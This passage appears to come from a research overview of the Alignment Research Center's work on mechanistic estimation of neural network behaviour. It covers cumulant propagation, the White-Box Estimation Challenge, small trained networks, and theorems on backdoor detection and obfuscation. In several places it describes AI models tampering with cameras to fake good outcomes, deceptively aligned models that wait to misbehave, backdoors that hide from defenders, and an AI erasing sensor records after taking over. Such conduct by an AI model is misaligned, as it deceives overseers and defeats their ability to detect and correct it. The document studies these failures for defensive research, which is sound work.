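avg_{c,s} (G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − avg_x M_{T(s)}(c, x))² ≤ ε² avg_{c,s} Var_x M_{T(s)}(c, x)

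for every ε > 0.

The same estimator must work for every way of training the architecture, but the explainer can depend on the training procedure T. The principle implies that an explainer for gradient descent exists, but someone would still have to invent it.

The random seed also prevents E from simply having the right advice written into its own program. If the network were fixed, E could output that advice immediately, however hard it would be to find. With a random seed, E must produce different advice for each network that T might produce, and it has only about as much time as T.

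This version replaces random circuits with the networks that T produces from random seeds. Random initialization is the special case where T just returns random weights. E then has no time to compute anything interesting, so the advice might as well be empty. Longer training moves the weights further from their random start, but it also gives E more time to work out the advice. Hilton compares this with a proof by induction, where the base case is the network at initialization and the inductive step is a small update to the advice after each gradient descent step.

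The train-and-explain version uses the networks from different seeds only to average the estimator's error, so it does no harm if a deceptive network looks typical because nearly every seed produces one. If every seed led to a network that misbehaved on 5% of its inputs, G would still have to arrive at about 5%.

ARC averages over seeds partly because an estimate for a single network could be close by chance. But the average also allows large errors on a few seeds. With a million forward passes and a variance of 1/4, G could be off by a percentage point for one seed in a thousand and still meet the limit, while sampling would typically be off by a twentieth of a point for any network. If a developer reruns the training until one of these bad seeds turns up, the reruns amount to a slower training algorithm, and the principle calls for an explainer with correspondingly more time. That explainer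 may have to assert, without proof, that the search picked an unlucky network. If a developer trains once and happens to hit a bad seed, the explainer gets no extra time to account for it.

The worst-case principle is the special case in which T and E both have unlimited time. T can then search for the weights that are hardest to explain, and E can search for the most helpful advice, so the statement covers every possible θ. If T has limited time, the statement covers only networks that T can find, but E's time is similarly limited. ARC thinks a suitable explainer exists whatever the limits on T's time or memory. This claim formalizes Christiano's argument about search but adds no evidence for it. Wu and colleagues think estimators for trained networks will probably need access to the course of training, because otherwise they could not identify the relevant structure.

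An explainer that takes as long as training doubles the total computation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this an alignment tax of 100%, where the tax is the extra resources needed to make a system safe, and considers it small relative to the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. However, the formal statement allows any constant factor, so an explainer that took fifty times as long as training would satisfy it too. The doubling includes only the computation that produces the advice. Each estimate can take another 1/ε² forward passes, and ARC would need a great many estimates because it wants to train models against them.

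### Estimators with a compute budget

In 2026, Christiano described a revision in which a compute budget replaces ε. ARC used to picture one estimator G(X | π), which estimates a quantity X with the help of an argument π. It now pictures a family of estimators G_m(X | π), one for each budget m. If X is a random quantity, such as the average output of a random network, π can be empty. If X comes from a highly structured network, π has to explain that structure. For a network with a trillion parameters, Christiano hopes for a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that helps G_m estimate the answers to random questions about the network.

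ARC had earlier expected to explain particular behaviors, so it would have had to decide which details to include in the explanation. In the revised version, the explainer learns π during training to explain the whole network. Details with no structure behind them, such as the count of 502 ones among 1,024 cases, stay out of π, and G_m computes them as its budget grows.

Christiano also expects mechanistic estimates to gain more from extra compute than sampling does. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes ARC's "bold conjecture" that mechanistic estimates improve in accuracy faster with compute than the best empirical method on all problems. He thinks they can be much more efficient on some problems, such as predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

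The single explanation is meant for typical questions. If someone asks a very specific question that takes n bits to state, Christiano allows n extra bits of advice. There are 2^n questions of n bits, and even a good estimator will be badly wrong about a few of them by chance. Searching for the worst one applies up to n bits of selection, which n bits of advice are enough to offset. For a 1,000-bit question, the extra advice is negligible next to a trillion parameters.

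But ARC's intended use involves a much larger search. *Competing with sampling* describes a scheme in which developers search for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes as likely as possible, then train the model to avoid catastrophes on it. This distribution is deliberately chosen to be difficult and may have a very large number of adjustable parameters of its own, so the guarantee for a random context does not cover it. The extra advice would presumably have to come from an explainer that follows both the search for the distribution and the training of the model.

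## What has been shown for random and small trained networks

ARC has shown that a mechanistic estimator can beat random sampling on networks with random weights. For trained networks, it has only a partial solution to one artificial problem and explanations worked out by hand for two tiny networks.

### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons with L hidden layers of n neurons each. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the input is n independent standard normal numbers. The estimator reads the weights of one particular network and must estimate the average of each output over all inputs.

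For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this average has an exact formula. Each hidden neuron adds up normal inputs with fixed weights, so the sum is also normal. Its mean is zero, and its variance s² is the sum of the squared weights, which is about 2. The average of ReLU over such a variable is s/√(2π), or about 0.56. The average of an output is a weighted sum of these averages, so we can compute it without running the network on any input.

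A second hidden layer complicates this. Its neurons add up ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so the sums are only approximately normal. Their variances also depend on how the neurons in the first layer are correlated. Cumulant propagation tracks these correlations and departures from normality with statistics called cumulants.

First-order cumulants are the averages of single neurons, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of three neurons is the average product of their deviations from their own averages, and it can reveal a relationship that doesn't appear in any pair. Suppose two neurons are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a third is always their product. Every pair is uncorrelated, but the third-order cumulant is 1. In a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero, so the higher ones measure how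 far a layer's distribution is from normal.

The algorithm fixes a highest order K and then works through the network:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the input. Each coordinate has variance 1, and all other cumulants are zero.
2. At each weight matrix, it calculates the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer. This rule is exact.
3. At each activation function, it replaces the function by a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family suited to normal variables, and calculates the cumulants of the result up to order K. The full formula has infinitely many terms, and the algorithm keeps only some of them.
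4. After the last matrix, it returns the first-order cumulants as its estimates.

The basic method dates from 2022, when Christiano and colleagues proposed it for arithmetic circuits. Hilton writes that ARC found the details that make it accurate only after it had made beating sampling its goal. One of them concerns the third step. If two neurons Z_i and Z_j are jointly normal, their covariance after an activation function φ is

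Cov[φ(Z_i), φ(Z_j)] = Σ_{k≥1} (1/k!) a_k b_k Cov[Z_i, Z_j]^k,

where a_k and b_k depend on φ and on the mean and variance of each neuron. For two different neurons in a wide random network, the covariance is of order 1/√n, or 1/16 for n = 256. Each power is then 16 times smaller than the one before, so a few terms are enough. But if i = j, the covariance is the neuron's own variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider, and neither does the error from dropping terms.

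The algorithm avoids this by also expanding the powers of φ, which makes the variances of normal neurons exact for K = 2. When K is odd, it tracks one extra number per layer, such as the sum of the variances for K = 1. When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling with width and the method no longer did as well as sampling.

### What the theorem and the tests establish

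Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. Raising K by one multiplies the running time by about n and divides the squared error by about n, as does drawing n times as many samples.

A more efficient version stores the highest-order cumulants in a factorized form that takes up n times less space. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², this version takes time of order n/ε², faster than sampling by a factor of order n. The proofs do not cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues believe that they would extend to it with more work.

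The theorem guarantees an advantage at large enough widths but gives no threshold, so ARC also tested ReLU networks between 4 and 256 neurons wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers and K from 1 to 4, using five random seeds for each setting. It estimated the true averages from about 17 billion random inputs per network. With the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling at width 256 with two hidden layers. They did 10 to 100 times better with four hidden layers, and worse than sampling with eight once K reached 4. Spreading the sampled inputs more evenly, a standard improvement, made sampling at most about ten times better. In actual running time, the method is often slower than sampling because ARC has not seriously tried to optimize its code for real hardware.

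Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, as a share of the output's variance, is at most of order (L/n)^K, so for K = 4, doubling the number of layers L would multiply the bound by 16. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit. The same question is open for narrow networks, where the width stays fixed while the required accuracy increases.

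The results most encouraging for ARC's purposes concern rare events. To test whether cumulant propagation does better than answering zero, which the matching sampling principle allows, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average is a probability. They used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, and a budget of about 5,700 forward passes. With that budget, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation with K = 3 was still within 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it beat all the alternatives down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

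In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using gradient descent to minimize an estimated loss instead of a sampled one. This is possible because the estimates change smoothly with the weights. The smaller network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary gradient descent. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because the method's guarantees cover only random networks, and the smaller network's weights stop being random once training starts.

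The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has similar results for other random objects. One problem is to estimate the probability that a random direction makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with each of k random vectors. ARC's algorithm takes the vectors one at a time. After each, it replaces the function "all conditions so far hold" with its best low-degree polynomial approximation, and at the end it calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies the same general approach to counting the solutions of random logic formulas and to the permanents of random matrices.

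### A public contest on deeper random networks

In 2026 ARC invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms through the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests. Entrants submit an algorithm that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average of every neuron. AIcrowd ranks entries by their squared error on the final layer, which it reduces for entries that use less than the full computing budget, and decides the prizes by running the entries on new networks. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, and ARC encourages them to use language models.

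The networks changed from round to round:

| Round | Width n | Layers L | L/n | Budget per network (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10^10 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.72 × 10^11 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10^12 |

Each budget allows about 65,000 forward passes. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) presented the fourfold increase in depth as the change that would make Phase 1 much harder. For K = 3, the increase multiplies the conjectured error bound of cumulant propagation by 64.

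In the warm-up, the best entries appeared to combine third-order cumulant propagation with trained networks that took its estimates as input. In Phase 1, the best methods were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organizers then made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant propagation a better chance, but still expected depth to be a challenge. The Phase 2 networks have the same ratio L/n as the networks with four hidden layers and width 256 on which Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling.

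ARC had strongly expected the best possible algorithms for this problem to be mechanistic. Phase 1 doesn't refute this, because a six-week contest cannot show that no better algorithm exists. But it means that sampling remains hard to beat in practice on deep networks, even random ones. A mechanistic winner in Phase 2 would not change that for networks with 32 layers. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and the organizers do not appear to have published final results for either phase by early December.

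A separate prize goes to the method that most improves understanding of the problem. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC says it is less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by language models. This makes sense, since a trick that works only on random networks would not help ARC with trained ones.

### From random weights to trained ones

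In Hilton's comparison with a proof by induction, the results on random networks are part of the base case, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step is updating the advice, which would have to work after every step of gradient descent.

Cumulant propagation needs advice in trained networks because it tracks only low orders. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million groups of three, few enough for an algorithm to go through one by one, but about 370 billion groups of six. In a random network, the estimator can safely ignore the groups of six because none of them matters much. Training might make one of them crucial. That group could be identified with 48 bits of advice, eight per neuron, and the estimator could then track it along with the low orders.

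The analogy with induction is imperfect because the statement in a proof remains exactly true from one step to the next, whereas the estimates here are approximate. If each update increased the error by 0.01%, 100,000 steps of training would make it about 22,000 times larger. So the inductive step needs a way to keep errors from building up as well as to detect new structure.

Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as the sum of a structured component, which training selected for low loss, and a random component. The estimator could then use something like the current algorithm on the random component. Hilton also considers describing a distribution in which the trained weights are typical, but doubts that this idea works as stated. A network might begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to its own weights. The structure that matters could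 then be in the function's output, while the weights look random. In that case the advice should compress the output instead of the weights.

ARC has not carried out the inductive step for any network with several trained layers. The results on random networks do little to show that this step is possible, because the advice in them is empty. These results do provide a starting point, and they show that reading a network's weights can take less compute than running it, in a case where most people would have sampled.

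### Training only the second layer

The Alignment Research Center's first serious attempt to study trained networks uses a network with n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons, and a single output with its own activation function. The hidden layer's weights stay random, and gradient descent adjusts only v, the n₁ weights that connect the hidden layer to the output.

ARC wants an estimator that, given suitable advice, matches sampling for every possible v, on average over the random first layer. It also wants an explainer that reads the full training record and writes this advice in linear time. Together these would establish the train-and-explain version of the matching sampling principle for this kind of network.

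Let f be the output before the final activation function. If v is random, f is a sum of many unrelated terms, so it is close to normal and its low-order cumulants describe it well. Training can make the terms add up to something far from normal. Suppose the hidden layer uses tanh, and training makes f very close to the product of three input coordinates. Then f has mean 0 and variance 1, but its fourth cumulant is 24 and its sixth is 3,000. Because the cumulants grow with their order, an algorithm that keeps only the low-order ones discards the largest.

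An estimator that stopped at the second order would treat this f as normally distributed. If the final activation is ReLU, the estimator would give an average output of 0.40, but the true average is 0.25. Sampling would reveal the error within a few hundred runs.

ARC instead approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs and uses the polynomial's coefficients as the advice. It arranges the coefficients of the degree-d terms in a tensor, a table with d dimensions and n₀ entries along each. In the example, the only nonzero entries are in the degree-three tensor, at the positions for the product of those three coordinates.

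The tensors the estimator needs have to fit into a string about as long as v. With 100 inputs and ten million hidden neurons, the degree-three tensor has a million entries and fits easily, but the degree-six tensor has a trillion and does not. According to the Alignment Research Center, all the needed tensors fit as long as the estimator's time budget is less than n₁ forward passes.

ARC also believes that an explainer can learn the tensors alongside gradient descent, although it has not described a procedure. One plausible procedure relies on f being linear in v, which means that the change in each tensor depends only on the change in v and on the fixed first layer. Adding up this change over all the hidden neurons would be far too slow. For the tensor of degree three with 100 inputs, it would take about 10,000 times as long as the training step. But gradient descent changes each hidden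 neuron's weight in proportion to that neuron's activation on the current training example, so in a very wide random layer, this sum is close to an average that depends only on the example. The explainer could calculate that average directly and update the tensors in much less time than the training step takes.

This shortcut depends on the first layer staying random. In ordinary training both layers change, so the sum would no longer be close to a known average.

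The estimator still has to compute the cumulants of f from the tensors, a step that ARC had not solved in 2025. Each cumulant is an infinite sum. Computing each term means taking several copies of the tensors, matching up their indices in some pattern, multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The variance is simple to compute because the only patterns that contribute pair two copies of the same tensor, which gives a weighted sum of squared coefficients. Higher cumulants involve more copies and a rapidly growing number of patterns.

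If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For hidden layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was looking for faster ways to evaluate the patterns and a test to identify the negligible ones. ARC does not appear to have published a full solution since. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed trained networks as a key challenge.

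This is nevertheless the closest ARC has come to an explainer that runs alongside training. It is the only case in which ARC has identified a concrete form for the advice, a limit on its size and a reason to think an explainer could keep up with training. ARC calls the setting fairly narrow. Only one layer is trained, and the inputs are normally distributed random numbers rather than real data. ARC also suspects the finished algorithm might be so complex that it would be slower than sampling in practice.

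### Fully trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

AlgZoo is ARC's collection of small networks whose weights have all been trained. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and belong to four families, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. Some are transformers and others are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. ARC has spent by far the most effort on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Explaining one of these networks, in ARC's sense, means using its weights to deduce its accuracy on random normal inputs.

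The smallest network that ARC analyzed has ten parameters. It takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and is meant to pick the position of the smaller. It has two hidden neurons and gives each position a score. Because it uses ReLU and adds no constants, the difference between the two scores is linear within wedges of the input plane that meet at the origin. There are six wedges, and in each one the difference is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. The network is right whenever the difference has the same sign as x₀ − x₁.

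In four of the wedges, checking which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the sign is always right. In the other two, the coefficients agree to within about one part in 2,048, and the line where the network changes its answer is tilted very slightly away from x₀ = x₁. The network gets the inputs between these two lines wrong. Their share is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

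ARC also applied surprise accounting to this explanation. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights takes 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four wedges takes 4, and the two near-equalities take 11 each, for a total of 40 bits. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, so it considers the network fully understood.

Going through every wedge works only for very small networks, because the number of these regions grows exponentially with depth. The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. To avoid checking every region, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries among the weights. Their method roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, and they believe they more or less understand the network. They also used what they learned to build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

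The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could explain only parts of it. One neuron approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Another stores how much the most recent number raised that maximum. Three more combine these into other maxima, two of which each leave out one particular earlier number. This is useful because when the number left out is the largest in the sequence, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy.

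That accounts for five of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have many more connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of its handmade version. It also did not track the small errors in its approximations, which matter more for the more complicated neurons. So ARC has no good mechanistic estimate of the 95.3%. A sampler with 10,000 runs is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points, and a rough understanding of five neurons is not enough to produce an estimate that accurate.

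ARC has publicly challenged others to find a mechanistic method that estimates the network's accuracy as well as sampling does for the same compute. To rule out a lucky match, ARC proposes adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions. It would regard success on this network or on most of the larger AlgZoo networks as a major breakthrough. Judging by Christiano's comments under *Returning to ARC*, ARC had not succeeded by August 2026.

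Unlike cumulant propagation, these analyses concern trained networks, but people produced them by studying the finished weights. They are evidence that explanations exist for at least two trained networks, but they are little help in judging whether an algorithm could have found those explanations during training. The human effort was certainly far out of proportion to the compute needed to train ten or 32 parameters. ARC treats this work as a warm-up. It expects that a good estimate for the 432-parameter network would have to combine the search for meaningful neurons with the case-by-case method it used on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to do most of the analysis.

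## Structure that training could find and an explainer could miss

ARC cannot yet explain the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo. ARC may only lack the right method, but gradient descent may also build structure that is far harder to explain than to find. This could happen in at least three ways. A model may reach the same output through two mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart. It may be hard to work out how a network works from its finished weights. And a network that applies the same weights many times may contain structure that nobody trained into it.

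### Telling two mechanisms apart

In 2022, alongside its claim about finding explanations, ARC conjectured that we can always find an efficient discriminator, an algorithm that determines which mechanism produced a given prediction. Christiano called this the tractability of discrimination. In his camera example, the discriminator must determine whether a model predicted a smiling face because a person is there or because someone will tamper with the camera.

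Christiano's hardest test case comes from number theory. To check whether n is prime, the Fermat test takes a random number a below n and calculates the remainder when a^n is divided by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. The test is quick even for numbers far too large to factor. Primes always pass, and nearly all other numbers fail within a few tries. For example, 15 fails with a = 2, because 2^15 leaves a remainder of 8.

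But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a. If p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, a^561 and a have the same remainder when divided by 3, by 11 and by 17, and therefore also by 561. Composite numbers that pass for every a are called Carmichael numbers. There are 43 of them below a million, compared with 78,498 primes. They pass because of how their factors happen to be related, rather than because they have no smaller factors, as primes do.

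Someone who took "passes the Fermat test" to mean "is prime" would almost never be wrong about random numbers. The difference matters when someone searches for numbers that pass. For example, a search for a number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and always passes would return a composite number such as 561, because no prime above 3 is divisible by 3. Similarly, an AI that searches for actions that its model predicts will be followed by smiling faces will choose tampering if tampering is easier than keeping people happy.

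Good discriminators exist for primes. The Miller–Rabin test uses the fact that if n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only positive numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. When divided by 561, 2^280 leaves a remainder of 1, but 2^140 leaves a remainder of 67. The square of 67 therefore also leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 cannot be prime.

Christiano wants to know whether an algorithm could get from the Fermat test to a test like this mechanically. A number that passes the Fermat test is called a "probable prime", and the task is to turn a test for probable primes into a probabilistic test for primes. A probabilistic test can also make mistakes, but for any number, repeating the test with new random choices makes a mistake as unlikely as we like.

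The conversion should also need less extra information than the Fermat test contains. Otherwise, learning the stronger test could be much harder than learning the Fermat test. ARC imagines advice that marks which parts of the Fermat test to randomize. One known test that comes close to this form replaces a with a + X, for an unknown X, and checks whether (a + X)^n equals a + X^n apart from multiples of n. Christiano thinks a short conversion might exist for this test, but he doesn't have one. People knew the Fermat test long before anyone found a better one in the 1970s. With an automatic conversion, they would have learned something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers, which Christiano calls a "tall order".

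He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. In its favor, he knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to tell them apart. But the conjecture covers all circuits, and some circuits detect that a hidden structure exists without identifying it. Suppose there are as many workers as jobs, and a table has a row for each worker and a column for each job. Each entry is a random number if the worker can do the job and 0 if they can't. The table's determinant is almost certainly nonzero if every worker can be given a different job that they can do, and zero otherwise. But calculating the determinant does not produce an assignment of workers to jobs.

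Cryptography has a case that comes close to a counterexample. Let N be the product of two large primes. For any x that shares no factor with N, the Jacobi symbol is easy to calculate without knowing the primes. It is the product of two signs, one for each prime. If x is the remainder of a square number divided by N, both signs are +1 and the symbol is 1. The symbol is also 1 if both signs are −1, which is true of equally many x, none of them such remainders. Cryptographers have long assumed that no efficient algorithm can tell these two cases apart without the primes. It is debatable whether the two signs are part of the usual calculation's mechanism. The calculation never uses them, but the Fermat test never uses the factors of n either. Nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to settle such disputes, and Christiano gives this as one reason why the lack of counterexamples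 is weak evidence.

### Why a missing discriminator would be worse

If finding explanations took too much computation, people could still try to train a discriminator on labeled examples to tell whether a model predicts a face because of a person or because of tampering. If no efficient discriminator exists, training could not find one even with perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations. Interpretability would not help either, because no matter how well someone understood the model, they could not efficiently tell the two cases apart.

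ARC concludes that any solution that works for arbitrarily capable AI would then have to use some other feature of tampering. Developers could install enough cameras and other sensors to make tampering harder than doing the task properly. Or they could make the sensors just hard enough to fool that nobody could do it by accident, and then look for signs of a deliberate attempt. Christiano is uneasy about relying on better sensors because an AI that took over could erase their recordings, and because safety would depend on the defenders staying stronger than the AI. But he thinks the problem might remain manageable for a long time, possibly even with AI well beyond human ability.

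The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not appear to have published a solution to the primality problem since. In ARC's 2026 overview, Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea of detecting an unusual mechanism into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that this work has mostly been set aside for now. ARC's closest result is a set of theorems about backdoors, which it presents as an analogy for telling mechanisms apart.

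### What is proved about backdoors

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studies a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker first chooses a function f from some class, such as all decision trees of a certain size. An input is then drawn at random to be the trigger. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class, which must differ from f on the trigger but agree with f on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which. If the attacker could choose the trigger, f and f* would be interchangeable and the defender could only guess.

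With unlimited computing time, the defender can almost always win if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The number d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For neural networks, d is roughly the number of parameters. The defender trains new functions on samples of the given function's outputs and takes a vote of their outputs on the suspicious input. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has an 82% chance of containing no input on which f and f* differ. A function trained on such a sample will probably agree with f about the trigger.

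The results for a defender limited to polynomial time depend on the class:

- If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, an efficient defense exists.
- The reverse is not true in general. Christiano and colleagues prove this for programs that can consult a random function, and conjecture that it also holds for ordinary programs.
- For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defense exists, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

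The fact that gradient descent learned a network does not show that the network is safe. The first result requires an algorithm that can learn every function in the class, for every distribution of inputs, whereas a training run succeeds with one function on one dataset. The defense also relies on the trigger being chosen at random. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) concedes that this is unrealistic for a model that behaves well in training and waits for a chance to misbehave, because the model's own reasoning would determine when it acts. A fresh model trained for comparison could also be deceptive.

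Decision trees provide a more encouraging example, at least when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer. An answer reached after 30 bits applies to only one input in 2^30, about one in a billion. An attacker who may change the output on very few inputs therefore has to use an answer reached after many bits, in either f or f*. Random inputs rarely lead to such an answer in f, so the defender can count the bits read for the given input and raise an alarm if there are too many. This takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic because it examines how the function arrives at its output. But this defense does not extend to Boolean formulas in the obvious way. They give an example of a formula that handles one rare input differently, although no gate ever receives an unusual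 combination of bits.

### Finished weights that hide their structure

The result about Boolean circuits relies on obfuscation, rewriting a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its input-output behavior. In the version cryptographers use, if two programs of the same size behave identically, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which of them a rewritten program came from. Suppose only one of the two works by some neat mechanism. An explainer that could find this mechanism in the rewritten code could also tell which program the code came from, so no polynomial-time explainer can find it.

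A neural network is also a program, and Winer writes that standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if someone obfuscated the network's weights in this way. ARC replies that an explainer watches the structure form during training. Someone who sees a computer multiply two 500-digit primes knows the factors of the product without having to factor it. Similarly, the attacker in ARC's theorem uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the backdoor. ARC concludes that knowing how a model was trained could "perhaps" make detection feasible even in the worst case.

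Winer is more confident, and thinks an explainer that follows the training process can probably extract everything the model learns, even though this would be infeasible from the finished weights. Whenever the model learns something new, the explainer adds it to the advice. In one of the Alignment Research Center's examples, a model learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. If the model then planned to use this knowledge against people, the estimated risk of catastrophe would include this danger even if no human knew about the chemicals.

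### Whether gradient descent hides structure

ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as its cryptographic construction. A good reason to agree is that obfuscation makes a program much larger without changing what it does, so it would use up a network's capacity without lowering the loss.

ARC finds a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, and points out that people still can't understand most trained networks. But people's failure to understand them is weak evidence that an algorithm couldn't. People can't fully understand the 432-parameter network either, and it has very little room for cryptography, so its structure is probably just messy.

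ARC's plan could make hidden structure more likely, because it involves training models to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe. Gradient descent can do this by making the model safer or by moving the danger into a mechanism that the estimate doesn't account for. If the second is easier, training will select for structure that the explainer misses, even though nobody intended it.

### Whether a training record reveals it

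A complete training record determines the weights, but the explainer still has to find the structure in them within its compute budget. This may be harder than ARC's analogy with the secret key suggests. An attacker uses the key to build the backdoor, so the key appears in the record of the attacker's work. Gradient descent uses no such key, and its record of examples, gradients and small weight changes need not include a description of the structure those changes produce together.

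Suppose, for example, that gradient descent learned the Fermat test from a million random numbers, none of them a Carmichael number. The training record would contain the numbers, the correct answers and every change to the weights. An explainer might learn from it why the network does well on random numbers. But the record would contain no example of a composite number that passes the test, and the explainer would still have to find its own discriminator, something like the Miller–Rabin test, to tell such numbers from primes.

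The training record is sometimes incomplete because developers often start from a model that someone else has already trained. If no explainer followed the earlier training, the developers have only the finished weights from it, and would have to repeat that training to get the rest of the record.

The training program could also be obfuscated, and then following its steps might be no more informative than reading the weights. This does not formally refute the train-and-explain version of the matching sampling principle, because the explainer for each training program could have that program's secret built in. But someone would have to know the secret to write that explainer. Ordinary gradient descent does not have this problem because its code is short and public.

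### Structure from repetition

A network with random weights has no training process to observe, but it can still contain structure if it reuses the same weights. In a random multilayer perceptron, each layer has its own weights, unrelated to what the earlier layers computed. A recurrent network multiplies its state by the same weights at every step, so after the first step the state depends on the weights that will multiply it next.

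Suppose a signal passes through ten steps, and each multiplies it by a random weight drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, the signal is multiplied by 0 if the ten weights are independent, but by 945 if all ten steps use the same weight w, because w^10 has mean 945. Wide layers weaken this effect, but a recurrent network can run for far more steps than a perceptron has layers. Cumulant propagation can drop high-order terms in random perceptrons partly because each new layer's weights are unrelated to those terms, which is no longer true when the weights repeat.

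Repetition can also produce patterns that last. A machine with 20 bits of memory, for example, has about a million possible states. If it applies the same randomly chosen rule at every step, it will typically return to an earlier state after about 1,300 steps, then repeat a cycle of several hundred states. If a coin toss fixes each state's output as 0 or 1, the average output over a million steps is usually about two percentage points away from 50%, because it depends almost entirely on the states in the cycle. With a new random rule at every step, the average would typically be off by about 0.05 percentage points. Averaging over all starting states does not bring the fixed-rule result much closer to 50%, because on average about three quarters of them lead to the same cycle.

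This cycle is easy to explain because an estimator that runs the machine for a few thousand steps will find it, much as an explainer finds gliders by simulating random cells. With 100 bits of memory, a full cycle would take about 10^15 steps to appear and would have no effect on a run of a million steps. The difficult cases are patterns that involve only part of the memory, last for a while and affect one another. Recurrent networks can in principle run any program, so there is no limit to the kinds of pattern that could arise.

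This is why the Alignment Research Center expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random perceptrons. It thinks solving them could be major progress toward the matching sampling principle in general, because the same estimator could also handle structured networks if the plan to use compression as advice works. But in the random networks, the estimator would have to find any structure without an explainer's help.

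The problem arises in language models as well as in older recurrent networks. A language model generating a long answer applies the same weights for every token and takes its own earlier output as input.

### Which failures the conjecture could detect

An explainer can fail because no explanation exists, or because one exists but takes too long to find. The no-coincidence conjecture is only about whether an explanation exists.

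Obfuscation alone does not make the conjecture false. Suppose someone takes a circuit that has P for a simple reason and obfuscates it. The advice can be the original circuit, the reason it has P, and the random choices made in obfuscating it. V can then repeat the obfuscation, check that the result matches, and accept. This should not make V accept too many random circuits, because very few circuits are obfuscated versions of smaller ones. So the conjecture could be true even if nobody could efficiently find the advice from the obfuscated circuit. Dunbar and Aaronson describe the conjecture as a way to measure what methods that look inside a model can do in the average case. But in the conjecture, V is given the advice, whereas someone who studies a real model has to find it.

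Some reversible circuits repeat one block of gates many times. The conjecture requires V to accept every such circuit that has P, given suitable advice, so it would be false if repetition could give circuits P for reasons that no short advice can convey.

The conjecture does not cover a missing discriminator, even though that is also a failure of existence, because V only has to judge whether a whole circuit plausibly has P, not why a particular input gave a particular output. It also does not cover the case of primes, where the discriminator exists and the open problem is how to find it automatically.

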